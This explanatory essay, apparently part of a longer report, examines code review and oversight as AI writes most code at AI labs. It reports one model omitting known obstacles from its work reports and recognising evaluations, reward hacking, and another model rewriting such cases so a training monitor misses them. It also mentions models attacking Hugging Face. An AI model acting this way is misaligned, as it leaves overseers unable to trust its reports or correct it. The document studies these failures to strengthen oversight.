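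OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting to users had been one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so a measured decline in that area was not enough by itself to block a release. The decline may have been smaller this time, but the press reports on the September decision give no scores for comparison.

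The same safety report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, and the company has more reason to listen to a tester who finds the model's everyday behaviour slightly off.

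## Changes written and reviewed by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone has to check all the extra code, whether or not it is useful.

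AI-written code makes review harder. Reviewers have more to read, and they can't count on the person who submits a change to understand it, because that person may never have read it closely.

### More changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after first using an AI tool, compared with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Under the strictest controls, output grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Most companies would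 probably see less growth, because this one paid for AI tools without usage limits.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as many to review. The table shows how review changed over the study.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
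| Share labelled as written by AI | near 0% | about 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes that no other person examined grew much faster than these percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the 89% applies to early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

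On the same scale, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, but it is impossible to tell which from the records.

Open-source projects show a similar change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organisations and counted reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, regular contributors' code output grew to a median of 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures suggests that people were writing 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments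 per contributor as before, on nearly three times as much code. This is only a rough calculation, because the figures cover different sets of changes.

### What a flat revert rate can show

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and that individual developers' shares did not rise after they adopted AI. Reverts might have become more common if less human review had let many more defects through. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, but this is poor evidence about quality because the review used to decide what to merge had also changed.

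A revert happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. If 4% of changes contain an escaped defect and developers revert half of those changes, the revert rate is 2%. The rate stays at 2% if the share of changes with an escaped defect later doubles to 8% but developers revert only a quarter of them. Developers might well revert a smaller share once AI makes repairs quick to write. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

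The researchers also checked what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. This check would miss slower problems, such as the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning, which lasted 15 days.

The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden, large rise in obvious breakage. It could mean that automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, that the missing human reviews had never caught much, or that more defects now go unnoticed. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, a company with 3.1 times as many changes would release about 3.1 times as many faulty ones.

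### Authors who have not read the code

A person who writes code by hand checks it before the reviewer does, but when an AI model writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite an employee in Anthropic's report who realises, on days when everything breaks, that they have no idea what they have been doing.

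Reviewers should probably be most careful with changes from people who don't know the code, but they may be less careful with these changes when they are made with AI. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of pull requests made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code. Most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved pull requests made with AI faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests made without AI.

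How quickly a change merges is weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but pull requests from four out of five agents received more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for the size of the change, the author and the month. Agents' changes in open-source projects may merge quickly because people give agents smaller and clearer tasks.

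### Which changes still need a person's approval

Anthropic loosened its rules for reviewing code over 2026. In March it introduced an automated reviewer called Code Review and said that approving a change was "still a human call". In April it reported that people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases. Those codebases held most of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run infrastructure, but only some of the research code.

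By July some changes at Anthropic no longer needed a human reviewer. In an interview published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that each important part of Claude Code, including the system prompt, has a *code owner* who must approve every pull request that touches it. Anthropic increasingly relies on AI review alone for changes to the product's outer layers. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, describes a similar division across the company. Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes.

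Wu said that the team took more than six months to reach this point. It stopped requiring human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching 100% of the issues in them. That figure covers only known issues, so a defect that both the people and the AI missed would not lower it until the defect caused an incident. The team adds pull requests that cause incidents to a test set for later versions of the reviewer.

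Like other screening rules, a rule based on files can miss harmful changes, because a change in an outer layer can affect the core. At Cloudflare, a change to database permissions broke software that nobody had edited.

OpenAI's public accounts are less specific about approval. OpenAI says Codex, its programming agent, reviews every internal pull request. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team where agents do almost all the reviewing and people may review pull requests but don't have to. One team's practice doesn't show what OpenAI requires for changes to training code or ChatGPT's system prompt.

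A company can also skip human approval by accident. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the approvals a change needs. A team that requires one approval and expects it to come from a person may therefore merge code that no colleague has seen. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends requiring approval from code owners.

### How automated reviewers work

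An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model that wrote critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. To train it, people inserted bugs into code and described them, and the model learned to point out such bugs. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's later account of automated review, says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for everyday use.

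Most earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

Anthropic's Code Review sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel. The agents then check each suspected bug, discard those that fail the check and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Clinton adds that the agents must write a proof that a finding is valid.

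Both companies try hard to limit false alarms because engineers ignore a tool that often wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modestly lower detection rate in return for more reliable comments. They weigh the time a correct comment saves (*S*) against the time needed to check any comment (*V*) and the additional cost of a false alarm (*F*). If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, posting it is worthwhile when

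p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F).

If a correct comment saves two hours, checking it takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, an AI reviewer should post comments that have more than a 21% chance of being correct. If a correct comment saves 50 hours, the threshold falls to 1%. A reviewer that waits for strong evidence before commenting may therefore be suitable for finding display bugs but not bugs in a grader. OpenAI lets teams use written instructions to adjust the balance between catching defects and avoiding false alarms.

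### What the published figures measure

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200%, or tripled, in a year. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced Code Review. Like Microsoft's 15%, neither percentage is a detection rate. A pull request with four defects counts once, whether the comments identify one of them or all four. If only 30% of pull requests contained a defect, then at least 24 of the 54 in every 100 that received substantive comments had no defects.

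Anthropic also says that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share that were actually wrong could be higher, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it, or accept a plausible one without checking. OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. The other comments weren't necessarily wrong, since an author may decide that a real problem isn't worth fixing. The two companies' figures therefore can't show whose reviewer is more accurate.

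Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. It estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of those bugs before release, which is the company's most informative figure for real defects. These bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average. But the sample leaves out defects that nobody has discovered yet.

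OpenAI has measured detection more directly by testing its reviewer on changes with known violations of a project's rules, along with safe changes that resembled violations. According to OpenAI, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report when it had written rules to consult, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. Instructions helped the reviewer find the kind of problem they described, as a warning about a security flaw did for the volunteers studied by Braz and colleagues.

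Benchmarks based on real pull requests give much worse results. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and reported *F1* scores, which combine a reviewer's detection rate with its *precision*, the share of its reports that are correct. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate),

so it is high only if both are high. It was 0.847 on synthetic pull requests but 0.066 on real ones. A score of 0.066 implies that precision, the detection rate or both were below 7%. F1 was also 15 times lower on large changes than on small ones. The models almost never found certain performance problems, such as database queries that could return an unlimited amount of data.

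An earlier benchmark, *SWR-Bench* (2025), found that automated reviewers often made several invalid suggestions per pull request, and that one combination of tool and model averaged more than seven. It concluded that the tools were not ready for use on real projects.

These scores may understate how well the best current reviewers perform. The models and tools tested were often weaker than those the companies now use, and they may not have had access to entire repositories. A benchmark that counts only problems raised by human reviewers also treats correct findings that those reviewers missed as false alarms. Still, the drop from 0.847 to 0.066 is a good reason to distrust results on artificial bugs.

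### The back-test on a missed bug

In April 2026 Anthropic ran Code Review on the pull requests behind the bug that had made Claude Code forget its reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the necessary repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

Opus 4.6 may already have missed this bug. The change took effect on 26 March after passing human and automated reviews, and Anthropic wrote in its risk report of 7 April that its automated reviewer was then based on Opus 4.6. If the same model had reviewed the change in March, running it again would have added little.

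The back-test covers a single bug, so it can't establish a detection rate. A model can also find a bug in one attempt and miss it in the next, and Anthropic does not report how many attempts Opus 4.7 made. The engineers also knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories mattered. In ordinary work, the model would have to find the relevant code itself while reviewing many changes that contain no such bug.

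### When the aid is wrong

People who work with an automated system may accept its output, or its silence, without adequate checking, a tendency called *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

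If an AI reviewer reports a bug that doesn't exist, the author can usually check the claim. It is more dangerous for the AI to make no comments on a faulty change, because the human reviewer then has nothing to check. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Programmers seem to approve some AI requests almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of its individual requests for permission to act. Plans may be wrong more often than requests, so the gap doesn't show how many bad requests users missed. In addition, 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to stop asking before it ran shell commands, or to skip permission checks altogether.

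Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

### When the aid is withdrawn

People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of these examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22% in the three months after. The study did not assign the AI at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

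There is some experimental evidence of a similar problem in programming. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found in randomised experiments that using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library that was new to them, their ability to read code and their debugging. These developers were still learning, so the result doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. But companies will later need reviewers who can read code well, and those reviewers would come from today's learners.

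### A trial in which AI support helped

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that AI can improve a check when people redesign the process around it. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Usually one radiologist read each mammogram, but two read those with the highest scores.

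The AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists, yet screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other. Finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening that found nothing. In results published in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no worse, and it did. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups.

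These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues because Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, while MASAI measured the overall effect of software that was presumably right most of the time. Suppose a reader is right in 75% of cases without advice, 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. The advice helps overall only if it is correct in more than about 92% of cases.

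MASAI differs from most AI code review in two respects. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software saved work by deciding which ones needed a second reader. In the company that He and colleagues studied, almost a third of pull requests had no human reviewer. MASAI also followed women after screening, so it had a good measure of what screening had missed in both groups, while software companies rarely have a good measure of what their reviews miss.

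### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored during a long review, and it can notice problems that a person would miss. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. Code Review, an AI reviewer, flagged it, and the engineer who wrote the change said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

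It is less clear how much an AI reviewer adds when it reviews its own code. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of the reviewer's comments were followed by a code change when Codex wrote the whole pull request, compared with 53% when a person wrote it. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its detection rate on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. The reviewer may miss the same errors as the author, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find, or its tasks may differ from people's.

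That test could have missed the worst blind spots because it used only issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and a person had confirmed. If the author, the earlier reviewer and the new reviewer all overlook a certain type of bug, the test would not include it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measurement of whether the reviewer remains an effective check on its own model. They still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both types of code, which the figures support for bugs that someone has already recognised.

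Using several agents doesn't guarantee independence either. Clinton says that Anthropic's specialised reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". Different instructions make them look for different things, so an agent that checks only security may find what a general reviewer overlooks. But agents that run on the same model have the same gaps in knowledge. Even different models may miss the same bugs, since combining several did not improve the results in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*.

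An AI reviewer is more likely to add an independent check if it has information the author lacked or tests the change in a way the author didn't. It might read repositories the author never opened, consult rules written after past incidents, or run the code. Anthropic's automated reviewer also compares a change's stated purpose with its effects. This could catch a change that is described as logging but also sends a model's reasoning to a grader, if the reviewer can see the grader.

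Review by an AI model doesn't help much if the original request was wrong. Suppose an engineer asks a model to reward short answers, when the team wanted to reward answers without padding. The model writes a grader that counts words, and a second copy of the model confirms that the code does what the engineer asked. The code may have no bugs, but the engineer asked for the wrong thing. A colleague who knows why the team wanted the grader is more likely to notice the mistake, but only if the company still asks a person to review the change.

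## Working arrangements that reduce omissions

### Approvals that software enforces

A company can make review hard to skip by having software enforce it. The system that stores the code accepts a change only after someone other than its author has approved it, and servers and training runs use only code from that system. This stops an engineer from adding a line to a chatbot's system prompt without asking anyone, as an xAI employee did in February 2025.

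The gain from sending every change to a reviewer depends on which changes were skipping review. In the earlier example of a company that makes 1,000 changes a month, 29 changes were defective and 10 of those never reached a reviewer. Reviewers who catch 60% of the defective changes they see would stop about 11 of the 29. If software sent them every change, they would stop about 17. Raising their detection rate to 80% while the same 10 changes still skipped review would stop only about 15. The figure of 17 assumes that reviewers read the additional changes as carefully as the others, which is doubtful, because people in a hurry may look for a colleague who approves without reading.

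*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic protects its models' weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) against theft. For repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes, assigns critical parts of the code to designated teams, and accepts only edits with a cryptographic signature. A signature shows who made an edit but not whether the edit is correct. Anthropic chose these controls to stop attackers, so they protect the code an attacker would most want to alter. They could leave out a grader in another repository, even though a mistake in that grader could affect a whole training run.

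Anthropic says the controls did not significantly slow its engineers, but gives no measurements. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as unfinished work. Some exceptions are necessary. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday to curb GPT-4o's flattery, waiting until Monday for an approval would have prolonged the harm. But people will use an emergency route for ordinary work if it is quicker than the normal one, so a company has to record each use and have someone review the change afterwards.

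Edits also take effect unread when an author makes them after a colleague has approved the pull request and the old approval still counts. Requiring a new approval after every edit prevents this, but reviewers then have to return to a change even if the author only corrected a comment. Anthropic uses Claude to make these repeat reviews faster.

### Records and owners

Software can enforce approval only for changes that pass through it. To find changes that bypass it, a company can list every approved prompt, permission and network connection, and have a program compare the list with what is running. If Anthropic and Irregular had recorded that their practice systems should have no internet access, a daily comparison could have revealed the open connection within a day instead of six months. However, the comparison can't show whether an approved setting was a good idea.

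A named owner is a person or team who must approve a change and is accountable for the result. Companies usually assign owners to files, which works less well for a rule that applies to many files at once. Redwood Research suspected that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for the rule that graders must not see a model's reasoning. An owner for that rule would need the authority to inspect every group's training tasks. Having a named owner requires few resources, but it can delay work when the owner is away, and an owner can misunderstand a change like anyone else.

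### Smaller changes

Splitting a large change into several pull requests may get each file more attention. Shape of Code calculated that comments fall by 16% with each successive file. At that rate, ten files in one request would attract about half as many comments as they would in ten separate requests, assuming each file then got the attention of a first file. That assumption is generous, since people may tire over ten requests as they do over ten files. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is stronger evidence that long changes make errors easier to miss, but it did not test splitting a change up.

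Splitting a change into smaller requests takes time. The median wait for an approval at Microsoft was about 24 hours, so ten changes that each build on the previous one could take ten days. Splitting can also hide a defect that depends on two changes together. If one request adds the model's reasoning to a record and another lets a grader read the whole record, the grader can read the reasoning, but each request looks harmless to a reviewer who sees only that one. OpenAI had tested the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o separately, and each had looked beneficial.

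Small changes are more clearly useful after something has gone wrong. If a company releases them on different days, engineers can compare the release dates with the dates of the complaints and undo one change without losing the rest.

### Checklists and specific questions

A checklist reminds people of steps they know but may forget. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the operating team stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the instrument count. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that after eight hospitals in different countries introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11% to 7% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

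Ontario's hospitals did not see the same improvement. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted surgical checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, much as nurses record double checks that are rarely independent. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer complications to prevent, and the eight hospitals in the earlier study may have improved partly for other reasons, because that study had no control group.

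In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that asking developers to focus on security during code review made them far more likely to notice a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the checklist was tailored to the change.

A general instruction also leaves many errors unfound, as the warning about a security flaw in the holiday program did. About half of the volunteers missed the corner-case bug in that program, and Braz and colleagues note that Google's review guidelines explicitly tell people to look for bugs of that type.

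A question is probably more useful if the reviewer has to look something up to answer it. A reviewer can easily say yes to "Is the grader correct?" without checking, but to answer "Which pieces of text does the grader receive?" she needs to look at the code or, better, a printed example of the grader's input. For the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning, a good question would have been "What does the program send on the second and third turns after a pause?" Nobody has tested the last two questions, and both are based on errors that had already happened.

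Answering questions also takes time. Someone who reviews 44 changes a month and answers 30 questions for each, at half a minute per question, spends 11 hours a month on them. A company can save most of that time by including questions about graders only for changes to grader code, but then nobody asks them when a change elsewhere alters the grader's input.

### Planting errors on purpose

Seeded defects measure reviewers' detection rate and may also keep reviewers alert. The best-studied case is airport security, where *threat image projection* software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. As soon as the screener reports or misses the threat, the screen shows her that it was artificial, and her supervisors get a record of the result.

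Signal detection theory suggests how planting defects could help reviewers find natural ones. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who tried to make as few mistakes as possible found only 3 of the 20 defects in 1,000 changes. If her company adds 20 changes with planted defects that she can't tell from natural ones, the prevalence rises from 2% to almost 4%, and the criterion that minimizes her mistakes becomes less strict. She then finds about five of the natural defects, and her false alarms rise from about two to about five.

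This effect is hard to confirm for real threats at airports because they are too rare to count. Screeners may also learn what the inserted images look like and get better at finding them without getting better at finding weapons.

Planted errors are also an imprecise measure unless there are many of them. If reviewers find 12 out of 20, the detection rate for such errors could plausibly be between 39% and 81%. If they find 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. A company can therefore measure a whole department this way much sooner than it can measure one reviewer. The software that merges changes must also block planted errors even after a reviewer has approved them, so that they never take effect.

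Anthropic has run a similar test on an automated monitor that looks for misbehaviour during training. It gave the monitor known examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated the problem severe. The examples it did not flag reliably included cases in which the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

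Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught to make them harder to detect. With one attempt, the detection rate fell by between 1% and 60%, but every example still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the examples no longer counted as severe. The original 90% applies only to tricks Anthropic already knew.

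### Automatic tests of fixed requirements

When a requirement is simple enough to state exactly, software can check it on every change, whereas a human reviewer may get bored and miss a violation. One tool for this is the *canary string*, an unusual sequence of characters that researchers include in an evaluation's files. Anthropic searches for these strings to keep public alignment evaluations out of its training data. A company could use the same method to keep a model's chain of thought from reaching the grader, by inserting a unique string into the reasoning of some training episodes and stopping the run if the string appears in the grader's input.

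The string shows only whether text has moved from one place to another in recognisable form. It may not detect this if someone paraphrases a test question without copying the string, or if software summarises a model's reasoning before passing it to a grader.

OpenAI's automated system for detecting graders that receive the chain of thought is another such test. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, GPT-5.5 was not affected. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the system prevents the error, since the error may not have occurred in that model's training anyway. OpenAI also wrote that it was still working on better internal processes to prevent the error. The most reliable fix may be to remove the chain of thought before the record reaches any grader, so that teams don't each have to remember the rule.

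### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Some effects of a change, such as a sentence making a model worse at programming, are too indirect for any fixed rule to catch. Anthropic found the harm from its line on brevity by *ablation*, which means removing one part at a time and measuring what changes. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to ablate individual lines.

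Testing each line this way takes a lot of computing. In the earlier example, detecting a drop of 3 percentage points took about 860 tasks, with both prompts facing the same tasks. A prompt with 100 lines would need about 86,000 attempts, plus 860 with the full prompt. Even if removing any single line did no harm, two or three removals would appear to cause a significant drop by chance, so engineers would have to retest those lines.

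Removing one line at a time can also miss harm caused by a combination of lines. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either may change nothing because the other remains. Testing every pair in a 100-line prompt would take 4,950 comparisons. The line on brevity caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so Anthropic was partly lucky that removing that line alone revealed the drop.

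### Altering only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposed a test that could have caught Anthropic's grading error without anyone reading the reward code. Engineers change only the model's chain of thought in a random sample of training episodes, then have the reward code score both versions. If the score changes, the chain of thought affects the reward.

When the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, a single changed score proves that the change had an effect. A grader that is itself a language model may give the same answer different scores, so the engineers need repeated scores. If these have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, reliably detecting an average shift of 1 point takes about 16 scores for each version, by the formula used earlier. Redwood Research also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point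 in 1% of cases. This shifts the average by 0.01 points, which would take about 157,000 scores for each version to detect.

Engineers can make a rare effect much easier to see by adding its suspected trigger to every episode they test. Suppose a grader penalises a model only when its reasoning contains an admission of cheating, and 1 episode in 1,000 contains one. Comparing ordinary episodes with and without their reasoning would almost never show a difference. If the engineers add an admission to every episode in the sample, the penalty appears every time, although they still have to guess what triggers it.

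The test also can't detect reasoning that reaches a grader but doesn't affect its scores. That reasoning does no harm at first, but someone may later replace the grader with one whose scores it does affect. Checking the grader's input directly would reveal the problem before then.

### Reading a random sample

An inspector who reads a random sample may notice an error that nobody thought to test for. If a share *p* of the material is faulty and the inspector recognises a share *r* of the faulty samples she reads, then the chance that *n* samples reveal the fault is

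1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to two faults, one as common as the grading error in Mythos Preview's training and one about as rare as the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

| Faulty share | Share the inspector recognises | Chance that 100 samples reveal the fault | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 8% | 60% | 99.3% | 61 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% | 30,000 |
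| 0.01% | 60% | 0.6% | 50,000 |

At two minutes per sample, reading 100 takes a little over three hours and reading 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. Sampling can therefore protect against common faults in little time, but protecting against rare ones takes far longer. If 100 samples contain no fault that the inspector can recognise, the share of faulty material could still be about 3%.

The figures for an inspector who recognises 60% of cases assume that each sample gives her a new chance to find the fault. That is reasonable if she overlooks some cases because she is tired. But if 60% of inspectors know that the reasoning doesn't belong there and the other 40% don't, a randomly chosen inspector has only about a 60% chance of finding the fault, however many samples she reads. In that case, telling her the rule beforehand helps far more than giving her more samples.

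Faults often affect all tasks of one type, so a company can catch more of them by sampling every type than by sampling at random. If one of 200 equally common types is faulty, 200 random samples have a 63% chance of including it, while one sample from each type is certain to include it. Redwood Research also suggested paying special attention to the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end. It noted that sampling is harder before the first model has been trained, because the company may not yet have a representative set of tasks.

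### Releasing to a few people first

Some defects will escape all of these checks, so companies also try to limit the harm. In a *staged release*, a company first gives a change to perhaps 1% of users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, engineers can restore the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. A defect reversed at the 1% stage affects about a hundredth as many users as it would have in a full release over the same time.

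Users also provide much larger samples than evaluations do. If a defect raises the share of answers that people ask the model to redo from 2% to 2.2%, detecting the increase reliably takes about 81,000 answers from each version. A service that gives 10 million answers a day gets more than that from 1% of its traffic in one day.

A small early release reveals a defect only if the company measures something that the defect makes worse. Such releases revealed neither GPT-4o's sycophancy nor the three faults in Anthropic's serving software. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the model less capable would go through a broader set of evaluations, a gradual release and a *soak period*, in which the change runs for a while before the company widens its use. The bug in clearing old reasoning appeared after an hour's pause, so it would have occurred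 during a one-day soak period, but engineers would still have had to recognise it.

Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. Staff can catch defects early only if their version has the same ones, and an experiment on the internal version had made this bug harder to reproduce.

The evidence is better for giving new models to employees first. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Similarly, the most concerning early behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in internal use and not in its evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky the model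 was when it first gave it to employees, so this stage exposed the company's own systems to the risk.

### Why a training run is harder to take back

Developers can run two versions of a product at once, so they can test a change on 1% of users without exposing the rest. But a training run produces one model, so if 1% of its episodes have a faulty grader, the resulting updates alter the weights that every user will later rely on.

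Developers can save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and return to one if they find a fault, but they lose all the training done since then. If a fault enters a 60-day run on day 10 and engineers discover it on day 50, they lose 40 days of training. Engineers are also less likely to discover a fault quickly during training than after release, because nobody outside the company is using the model and complaining.

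Returning to an old checkpoint doesn't repair other models that have already learned from the faulty one. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier models, which can pass on the earlier models' flaws. According to Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, that model learned early in training from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

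In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as producing data or grading other models, so that they could remove the effects if necessary, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If the model had produced data, this might mean deleting examples and retraining, which could cost more than the original error if several models had used them.

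A smaller run is the closest equivalent to a staged release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. A small run can reveal that a grader is receiving the wrong text, since that error doesn't depend on the size of the run. It reveals less about behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

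### Safety cases and the reforms of 2026

OpenAI made that August announcement after its models attacked Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it now required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

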